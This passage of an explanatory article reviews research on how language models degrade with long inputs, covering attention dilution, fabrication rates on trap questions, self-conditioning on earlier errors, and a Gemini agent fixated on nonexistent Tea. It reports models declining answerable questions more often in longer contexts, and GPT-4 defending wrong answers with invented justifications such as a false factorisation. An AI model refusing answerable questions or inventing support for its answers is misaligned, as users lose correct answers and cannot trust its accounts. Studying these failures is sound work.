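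GraphWalks, another common test, requires more than retrieval. The model gets a long list of links between meaningless codes and has to follow the links outward from a starting point or, in an easier version, name the codes that link directly to a given one. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model, lists its score on the harder version as 80.0% with inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. On the easier version, Mythos Preview scored 97.7% at the same lengths, according to *Section 6* of the same summary. The online reference jc-aiwiki lists 79.4% at a million tokens for Mythos Preview's successors, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 68.1% for Opus 4.8.

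The two versions differ by 18 points at the same input length, so the difference comes from what the model must do with the text. GraphWalks also can't isolate the effect of length because, as Chroma points out, a longer input contains a bigger network, and following links through a bigger network is harder in itself.

Anthropic has since moved to a different kind of test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 include only ProgramBench under long context. The agent receives a finished program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. The runs resemble real work and vary in length up to the full million tokens, which is why Anthropic considers this a strong measure. But nobody fixed the lengths in advance, and a larger program takes both a longer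 context and more skill to rebuild, so the scores don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In the earlier of the two reports, Opus 5 passed 83% of the checks after one session and 93% after five, with a fresh context each time. The improvement may have come from the fresh contexts or simply from more time to work.

### Competition for attention

Chroma did not establish what causes the decline. One possible cause is the way models calculate attention. A model contains many attention heads, small components that each gather information from earlier tokens. Before the model writes a token, each head scores every earlier token for relevance. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Every additional token takes some share of that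 total, however irrelevant it is.

Suppose one token contains what the head needs, and its score is 8 points higher than that of each of n other tokens. Its weight is then

e^8 / (e^8 + n)

where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 other tokens the relevant one gets 75% of the attention, and with 100,000 it gets 3%. What the head passes on is then almost entirely an average of irrelevant material. A bigger advantage gives more protection:

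| Other tokens | Weight with an advantage of 8 | Weight with an advantage of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

This could explain why the models Chroma tested failed first on the loosely worded needles. If a needle that repeats the question's words has an advantage of 12 and a loosely worded one has an advantage of 8, both stand out clearly among 1,000 tokens, but only the first does among 100,000.

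Dilution doesn't impose a fixed limit. To keep a weight of 75%, the advantage has to grow by only 2.3 points each time the input becomes ten times longer, from 8 at 1,000 tokens to 12.6 at 100,000. A model could learn to produce bigger differences, and the improvement between releases suggests that developers have found ways to train for something like this. Real heads also don't give all irrelevant tokens the same score. The formula can't explain why models did better on the shuffled texts, which had the same number of tokens. Coherent text must either raise its own scores or lower those of the needle.

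Items similar to the target draw much more attention away from it than unrelated text does, an effect researchers call interference. At step 60 the invoice agent needs the latest total, but its context also contains 59 older totals in the same format. If each older total has an attention score 7 higher than ordinary text, it draws as much attention as e^7, or about 1,100, ordinary tokens. Together the 59 totals draw as much as 65,000 tokens of unrelated text. Unrelated text blurs the attention head's output, whereas a similar item with a high score supplies a specific wrong value, such as the total from step 57. In Chroma's distractor test, two of the four distractors appeared repeatedly in the models' wrong answers, and models that find a single needle nearly every time score low on the eight-needle test.

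Du and colleagues' masking experiment removes both dilution and interference. A masked token gets no weight, so the sum in the softmax contains the same tokens as it does in the short problem. Yet with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy was 50 points lower on the variable sums and 21 points lower on the exam questions than with none, so dilution and interference can't be the whole explanation.

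### Distance and position

When the filler is masked, the long problem differs from the short one only in the distance between the evidence and the question. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so models need a way to encode each token's position. Llama and Mistral rotate the list of numbers that represents a token by angles proportional to its position. When an attention head compares two tokens, the difference between their angles depends only on how far apart they are. The head therefore has to learn which angle differences correspond to a given distance, and it can learn this only from distances that occur in its training texts.

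Training texts contain few pairs of tokens that are far apart. A text of 32,000 tokens contains 31,900 pairs that are 100 positions apart but only 2,000 that are 30,000 apart, and a text of 20,000 tokens contains none of the latter. Since most texts are much shorter than 30,000 tokens, a model is trained far more on connecting neighbouring sentences than on connecting a question with evidence 30,000 tokens back. Du and colleagues consider this bias the likely cause of the drop they measured under masking, in line with earlier work by An and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. It would also explain why the commercial models were much steadier, if their developers trained them on more long texts.

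Distance can't explain the whole loss either. When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, the question still came right after the evidence, as in the short problem, yet Llama lost between 7 and 20 points. The spaces could have taken up attention in that version. Masking prevented this but kept the distances long, and accuracy still fell, so at least two mechanisms are at work in these small models.

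Llama's results don't fit this division. It did worse with masked filler than with blank spaces on all four tasks, by 13 points on school mathematics and 18 on programming. Masked filler should be easier, because the distance is the same and the filler no longer competes with the evidence. Mistral did better with masked filler on three of the four tasks. A gap of 30,000 masked positions never occurs in training, so the gap itself may do some harm. Putting the masked filler before the evidence would be a useful check. Only relative distances matter in these models, so the calculation should then be the same as in the short problem, and accuracy shouldn't fall. If it did, the fault would lie in how the experimenters applied the mask.

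Accuracy may depend on where information sits in the input, as well as on its distance from the question. A token near the start can influence every token after it, and one near the end is close to the answer, which would give both an advantage over tokens in the middle. The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Lost in the Middle* found it clearly, and the models Chroma tested copied the odd word best when it came early. But Chroma found no notable difference between the 11 positions where it placed its needles. The bias can't explain the losses in Du and colleagues' experiments, because they put the evidence at the beginning or directly before the question, where models should do best.

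Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite another explanation, that attention can carry only a limited amount of information across a long input. If so, longer inputs should hurt the variable sums more than a task that depends on a single fact, because the sums require the model to carry several values forward at once. The sums did suffer most when the filler was essays. But when the evidence was next to the question, Llama lost about as much accuracy on the exam questions as on the sums.

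### Reciting the evidence before solving the problem

If a longer input makes a model less accurate even when it can find the evidence, copying the evidence into a new, short input should help. Du and colleagues tested this with two calls to the same model. The first call has the model recite everything in the long input that is relevant to the question, and the second gives it only the recited text and the question. The evidence is then close to the question and competes with few other tokens, so the method should work whichever mechanism causes the loss of accuracy.

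Reciting raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input included 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler, so about 6 of the 31 points gained may be unrelated to length. Even with reciting, accuracy was almost 10 points lower on the long input than on the short one.

GPT-4o gained much less. On a question-answering task from RULER that may require several documents, its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On an easier task, its accuracy at 128,000 tokens stayed at 88.2%.

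The method depends on the first call copying the right material. Du and colleagues left the two small models out of the RULER test because those models often failed to find the right documents, and reciting the wrong ones made their answers worse. The invoice agent would face the same risk. If it copied the latest total and the new invoice into a fresh input but omitted the 5,000-euro rule, the model could not apply the rule in the second call.

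## Do models make things up more often as the context grows?

In most of the tests so far, the input contained the right answer, and a model failed by missing or misusing it. Inventing invoice 0419 was a different kind of failure, because the folder held nothing for the agent to find. A model can be good at finding facts in its input and still bad at noticing when one is missing, so the two abilities need separate tests.

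### Asking about people who don't exist

To count fabrications, an experimenter has to be sure that the text contains no answer, and with real documents someone has to read all of them to check. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this with RIKER, a method that generates the documents from a database. A program fills the database with made-up landlords, tenants, sales agents, rents and dates, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, field reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear in several documents, as they would in a real company's files. Because the database holds every fact in the documents, a program can also mark the answers.

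About half of the questions ask for a fact from a single document, and a model's grounding score is the share of these it gets right. Most of the others require combining documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. Roughly one question in ten is a trap, which asks about a person with a plausible name who appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct reply to a trap is "unknown" or "not applicable", and the fabrication rate is the share of traps that a model gets wrong. This rate includes answers taken from the wrong document, such as a pet deposit from a neighbouring lease, as well as invented ones.

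*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) applied the method to 35 open-weight models. With 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding scores, 91% and 90%, but they fabricated answers 3% and 50% of the time. Model size didn't explain such differences well. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion, while every GLM model stayed below 17%. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication depends largely on training.

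### Which models the headline compares

The 2026 study tested models on 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens of documents at four temperature settings, with eight runs of each combination and 172 billion tokens in all. The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. These are best cases, since Roig used each model's lowest rate across the four temperatures. The median model fabricated about 25% of the time even at 32,000 tokens.

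The three record rates come from different sets of models. Roig ran 35 models at the shortest length, 26 at the middle one and 11 at 200,000 tokens, because the rest don't support inputs that long. GLM 4.5, which set the first two records, was not among the 11. Only two of the seven models with rates below 10% at 32,000 tokens were tested at 200,000. This partly explains why no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens.

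Comparing each model with itself avoids this problem. All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median rise of about 10 percentage points. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models and fell for seven, and the median change was a rise of about 4 points.

The 2025 study, which used a single temperature, gives a less tidy picture. Ten models ran at all three lengths in both studies. Their fabrication rates, in percent, were:

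| Model | 2026: 32,000 | 2026: 128,000 | 2026: 200,000 | 2025: 32,000 | 2025: 128,000 | 2025: 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 40.9 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 | 10.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, reduced precision | 23.3 | 21.8 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 21.7 | 25.5 |
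| Qwen3 4B | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 36.1 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 47.1 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 47.2 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.4 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 45.4 | 52.3 |

In the 2025 study, seven of the ten models fabricated less at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. Qwen3 Next's rate fell the most, which Roig attributes to the small number of trap questions in the shortest test. Only about 11 of that test's 110 questions were traps, so always getting one of them wrong adds 9 points to a model's fabrication rate. Repeating the same 11 questions eight times doesn't reduce that effect.

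The small number of questions may not be the whole explanation. In a larger test in the same study, with four sets of 150 traps, Qwen3 Next's rate was 19.9%. The paper's text gives the length of that test as 128,000 tokens, but its table of experiments lists 32,000, and the token counts match the table. If the length was 32,000, the model has estimates of 41%, 20% and 7% at that same length. Its 3-point rise in the 2026 study means little compared with differences this large.

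The two studies agree better on what happens between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Over that range, the fabrication rate rose for eight of the ten models in the 2026 study and for nine in the 2025 study, although some of the rises were tiny. GLM 4.6 got much worse in both. The evidence that these models fabricate more at very long inputs is therefore reasonably good, but the size of the increase varies so much that an average is of little use to someone choosing a model.

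Neither study isolates the effect of length. In 2025, the shortest collection had 110 documents and the longest had 637, so a longer input also contained more real people who resembled the missing one and more pet deposits that a model could attach to the wrong lease.

### Temperature and endless repetition

Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, a model always picks the most probable token, and many users choose that setting for factual work. In Roig's comparison of four temperatures, zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, compared with about 22 expected if temperature made no difference. This is evidence in favour of zero, although Roig argues that the setting can backfire because one of the three higher temperatures did best in the other 48.

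Endless repetition, where a model repeats the same text until the software cuts it off, is a much stronger reason to avoid temperature zero. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature one. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, the figures were 14% and 2%. At 32,000 tokens, endless repetition was rare at any temperature. According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, a model at temperature zero can't stop repeating it.

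However, fewer loops don't guarantee better answers. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200,000 tokens, runaway answers fell from 184 to 4, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%.

### Closed models refuse more

Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, and tested no closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two open Qwen models. The models read an invented reference book with entries on 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. Sonnet and Gemini read up to 512,000 tokens of it, and the others up to 128,000. When asked for facts that the book doesn't contain, the five models fabricated no answers in 5,760 attempts.

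The open Qwen models scored zero too, so the difference from Roig's results can't come only from comparing closed models with open ones. The questions probably matter as well, because Eliav's entries follow a fixed list of attributes for each category. A fact missing from one star system is therefore likely to be missing from all of them, which leaves no similar value for a model to borrow. In Roig's question about a missing pet deposit, the surrounding leases do list one. Eliav's 5,760 attempts also came from only 120 different questions, repeated across models, text formats and runs.

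Eliav points out that a model that declined every question would also get a perfect score on this test. The models did decline more often as the book got longer. In another part of the experiment, Eliav stated a wrong figure for something in the book and asked whether it was right. The book contained the correct figure, so declining to answer was a failure. Haiku declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% of them at 128,000. Sonnet declined 15% at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000.

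But the models didn't decline every question. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet still answered 67% to 87% of ordinary questions about the book correctly, depending on the text format. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku answered 82% to 87% correctly in three of the four formats, but only 38% in plain text. Eliav suggests that developers may have trained recent models to abstain when unsure, which would replace some fabrications with refusals. That would usually be an improvement for the invoice agent.

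Closed models do overclaim when the text is messier. For *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent working on software tasks by typing commands into a terminal, then asked other models 529 questions about what had happened. About a fifth of the questions tested whether a model would notice that the record didn't contain enough information to answer. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 got 23% of these wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 39% wrong, although GPT-5.5's error rate on every other type of question was below 3%. GPT-5.5 was wrong only 0.1% of the time when tested on recognising unanswerable questions about a simple grid world.

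Errors on the unanswerable terminal questions became more common as the agent ran more commands, while most other errors stayed level or rose slightly. Longer text can't be the main reason, because the experimenters capped each record at 60,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 tokens, by removing the middle. Once a record passed that limit, later questions came with more of the history missing, as they would for an agent whose software deletes old text. This suggests that models may overclaim because evidence has disappeared, even when the context is short.

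### When the answer itself is long

Agents also write long texts, such as the closing report on the 80 invoices. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. These sources supported 94.5% of the facts in the 100-word biographies and 90.5% in the 500-word ones. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word one, about 10.5% of the facts in the remaining 400 words are unsupported, nearly twice the 5.5% in the first 100.

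Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. An error made further errors only slightly more likely, and this effect faded after the next fact. The length of the preceding text had almost no effect. Precision in a 200-word section on a person's career stayed near 92.5% whether the section before it had 100 words or 400. The amount the model had to write about one subject had a larger effect. Precision was 2 to 3 points higher when GPT-4o wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one, probably because the model first uses the facts it can recall most reliably and then runs out of them.

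Experiments with pictures suggest the same thing. Models that describe photographs tend to invent more objects towards the end of a description. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, which left fewer real objects to describe. The invented objects then appeared earlier in the descriptions. Cropping adds no text, so the number of words already written can't explain the change.

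Running out of facts is a less obvious explanation for hallucination when the facts are in the input. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise documents and scored how well the source supported each part of the summary, from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia articles, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Two of the other three models showed a similar decline, but Mistral 7B didn't. In summaries of 100 to 200 words, the drop was about the same for 1,000-token and 8,000-token articles, so it didn't depend on input length.

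Yang and colleagues suspect that a model's attention gradually shifts from the source to its own summary. They found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral, which fits their explanation, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

All these models are old or small by current standards, and the inputs and outputs were short. GPT-4o's precision was stable after 400 words of its own text, but we can't infer from this how precise it would be after 200,000 tokens of documents.

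### From single questions to chains of subtasks

None of these experiments measured fabrication in a model working through its own chain of dependent subtasks, so any conclusion about such chains is an inference from these results. Roig and Eliav asked single questions about finished collections of text, and the terminal questions concerned another agent's work.

Suppose 10 of the 80 invoices lack a tax number and the agent must record one for each invoice. If the chance of fabrication at each gap is independent and equal to Qwen3 Next's 2026 rate for 32,000 tokens, the agent will invent at least one number in 52% of runs. This rises to 66% at the same model's rate for 200,000 tokens, and falls to 11% at GLM 4.5's rate for 32,000 tokens. The choice of model and the number of gaps could therefore matter more than context length.

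A real agent might do better than this, because it can reopen the invoice or ask the supplier. It might do worse if the form doesn't accept a blank. Later steps can also use an invented tax number as if it had come from an invoice.

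## Do a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones?

An agent can carry an invented tax number from step to step without making any new mistake. Self-conditioning, the third of the four causes, would add new mistakes. For example, a mistake on invoice 12 would make the agent more likely to misread invoice 40, even though the two amounts are unrelated.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task to test this. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57. The model doesn't have to plan or use outside knowledge, so its mistakes are failures to carry out the procedure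 it was given.

The experiment used seven open models (four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3) with thinking switched off. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

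The first turn is unusually easy, though, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers the user supplied, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in which models keep a written counter, attributes its better results to the easier step, since the counter only goes up by one.

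Self-conditioning increases the number of mistakes that follow the first one, but it can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. Until a run's first mistake, the context contains no mistakes for the model to condition on, so the chance of a perfect run is the same with or without the effect. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each invoice, and this rises to 5% after its first mistake. It still finishes 45% of folders without a mistake, but the average number of mistakes per folder rises from 0.8 to 1.8. The increase makes no difference to someone who needs a perfect total, but someone who corrects the mistakes afterwards has more than twice as many to find and fix.

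### Rewriting the history

To look beyond the first mistake, Sinha and colleagues measured turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model updates the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. When the previous total is 10 too high and the next number is 25, the model is right if it adds 25, so an error carried forward is counted only once. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The growing context and the errors in it were both possible causes.

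To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the model's own errors can't be the reason. Sinha and colleagues attribute that loss to length, although the easy first turn may account for some of it. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, because the number of turns stays the same.

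Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as it contained more errors, but larger models overcame only the first loss. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. All three still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history grew. This is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, because the experimenters chose the errors themselves. In an ordinary run, a model might make many errors both early and late simply because that run is hard.

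Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is an unwanted effect of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. Earlier totals serve as examples of how to do the task, whether they are right or wrong, and a model trained to predict the most likely next token continues the pattern. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which would explain why increasing model size doesn't reduce self-conditioning.

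A problem they had with Gemma 3 supports this explanation. They had told the model to reason step by step before each answer, but when they deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers, it stopped reasoning after a few turns. It was copying the form of its earlier answers, whether or not those answers were right.

### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checks

Qwen3's earlier mistakes stopped causing later ones when thinking was switched on. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

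Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards thinking models for completing tasks, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever is in the context. Alternatively, the software deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model may approach each new turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Presumably the models added up all the earlier numbers again, which an agent can do only while the original inputs are still available.

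Writing out reasoning does not by itself prevent self-conditioning. Gemma 3 still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues gave it a history of generated step-by-step reasoning that contained errors. But Gemma 3 was not trained as a thinking model, and its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so either could explain the result. Running Qwen3 with its earlier reasoning left in the context would separate the two explanations.

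Removing the history helps non-thinking models. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer turns. A shorter history also means a shorter input, so this result doesn't show that earlier errors caused the later ones. Removing the history also works only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next step. The invoice agent would lose its list of suppliers and the 5,000-euro rule if its history were removed.

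Asking models to check their own work was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, recalculate it from the start. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. How much reconsidering helps also depends on the task. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) had models answer again with a cue to reconsider. This corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones in maths, compared with 5,380 corrected and 5,004 made wrong in crosswords.

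Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition were equally reliable, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900. These figures show how much thinking had already increased the number of simple steps a model could carry out, but they provide little evidence about self-conditioning across turns, because the model gives only one answer.

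### Defending a wrong answer

A model can also make a new error to support an old one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three sets of yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", were often wrong, and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, although that product is 9,685.

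Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 87%. Llama 2 70B, added in the 2024 version of the paper, rejected 94%. The models could recognise the rejected claims as false, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those errors, which Zhang and colleagues call snowballed hallucinations.

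The percentages may be somewhat too high. When a model has invented a factor or a flight, the correct answer to the follow-up question is always no, so a model that tends to answer no would do well without checking anything. GPT-3.5 evidently had no strong tendency to do this, because it rejected only 37% of its false factors. GPT-4 rejected 92%, which is harder to interpret because it could reflect either checking or a tendency to answer no.

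If committing to an answer too early causes the false claims, delaying the answer should prevent them. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did cut the average error rate from 83% to 4% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 9% for GPT-3.5. But the instruction also lets a model calculate before answering, so the improvement isn't due only to the delay. On harder versions that combined three questions in one, both models still got more than half wrong with the instruction, and over 65% of the wrong answers led to further claims that the model could identify as false. The instruction did not reliably help Llama 2, even on the simple questions.

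Zhang and colleagues trace this tendency to training data. People revise their drafts, but the published text rarely shows the mistakes they removed, so a model trained on it sees few examples of a writer stating something, noticing that it is wrong and taking it back. The model therefore learns to treat the text already written as correct.

### The tea that wasn't in the game

An agent's context includes its own notes. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an agent that an independent developer, Joel Zhang, built to play the video game Pokémon Blue. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly concluded that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it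 to the guard.

This first error came from the model's training, which had mixed up two versions of the game. Such errors could persist in many places because the software around the model kept a list of goals, summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and later compressed the summaries again. Google's report calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The agent could take a very long time to undo this, and meanwhile it pursued irrelevant or impossible goals. In one example, it planned to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move.

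Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini read the same context and looked for hallucinations and other problems. The report still lists this critic as one source of the fixations. A critic that reads the same false notes has no independent way to tell that they are false.

For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The agent then avoided several of the hallucinations from other versions, although the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. The change addressed the source of the first error but not its persistence.

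The case shows how a false statement can direct an agent's work for hours, but it covers only one agent, and nobody ran the same game from the same point with the false goals deleted. The case also doesn't show that Gemini reasoned badly once it had the wrong goal, since looking for Tea would be sensible if the guard did want it.

In a chain of agents, correct reasoning from a false fact can hide the original error. *The Hallucination Snowball*, a study of four agents that analyse company finances in sequence, planted 346 false facts at the first stage. Later agents used the false figures in calculations, then wrote up the results as prose. GPT-4o detected 72% of the false facts at the first stage and 51% at the fourth. When an agent divides a wrong revenue figure by the correct number of employees, its arithmetic is right, but a reader of the result no longer sees the wrong figure.

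### Pattern, commitment or false premise?

These cases suggest three ways one mistake could lead to another. The model may continue a pattern of errors, commit to an earlier answer and defend it, or reason correctly from a false premise. Deleting old errors should break the pattern, postponing the answer should prevent the commitment, and only a correction can repair the false premise.

The turn-100 test isolates the first explanation. Its scoring doesn't penalize a wrong starting total, so correct reasoning from a false premise doesn't lower the score. Commitment is also an unlikely explanation, because each turn brings a new number and there is no earlier claim for the model to justify.

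Zhang and colleagues' follow-up questions distinguish commitment from ignorance, but they don't show whether it matters that the wrong answer is the model's own. Testing that requires keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which older models caught an error more often when it appeared to be the user's than when it appeared to be their own. We would expect this difference if models commit to their earlier answers, but not obviously if they only continue a pattern of errors.

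Pakhomov and colleagues' own experiments are the best test of the third explanation. In the first, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. They took 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. The wrong value was still in the grid every time, and only the history differed. Each score is the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that the model got right.

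| What the history contained | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error and a note giving the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

Hiding the error lowered scores by 6 points, when it should have raised them if these models mainly continued patterns. A false premise explains part of the drop, because a model has no reason to revisit a square that the history lists as correct. But that square accounts for only 2 of the 6 points. The other 4 came from squares that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them. They also changed only one error per history, so they could have missed a weak tendency to continue patterns. Most runs reached their 24-step limit, which may also have affected the scores.

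In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the actual outcome of an action as well as the record of it. They stopped an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, just after it had changed some data, for example by sending an email. They then either kept the change or undid it, and independently showed the next model a success or failure message.

| | Message of success | Message of failure |
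|---|---|---|
| The change had taken effect | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| The change had not taken effect | 28% | 45% |

The model did better after a message of success only when the message was true. A model that copied the tone of its history should have done better after a message of success in both rows. On tasks where the change added a record to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false message of failure, compared with 4% after a true message of success. Trying again was reasonable given what the model had read. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may account for some of the difference.

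However, the models didn't always trust the record. They repeated the request in 53% of runs when the success message was false, compared with 10% when it was true. Something in the apps must have shown them that the change was missing.

Both experiments are evidence against cleaning up an agent's history without also correcting the facts. In the running sum, the last total in the conversation is the state of the task, so once the history is corrected, nothing else needs repair. But if the invoice agent has already emailed a supplier the wrong total, deleting the mistake from its context also removes the only information that would lead it to send a correction.

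### Self-conditioning in agents and newer models

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading failed agent runs that other researchers had already annotated. They counted a run as resembling self-conditioning if the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimate that this happened in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and about 20% in GAIA (general questions that require tools). These percentages are best read as upper estimates, because an agent that can't solve a problem will also fail repeatedly, even if its earlier failures don't influence it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that individual steps in such tasks are hard to judge, which is why they relied on the running sum.

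Among models of 2026, the evidence that earlier replies do harm comes mostly from conversations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on real conversations with chatbots. In one, the user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context, but when the reply was included, it carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy in maths conversations can fall when a model's past replies stay in the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites their work as evidence that leaving those replies out recovers much of the lost accuracy.

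The UMAP code was correct when the model wrote it, so the problem is wider than self-conditioning on errors. Most of the earlier replies in the main experiment came from stored conversations, not from the model being tested. Leaving out all earlier replies slightly lowered overall answer quality, since some requests refer to them.

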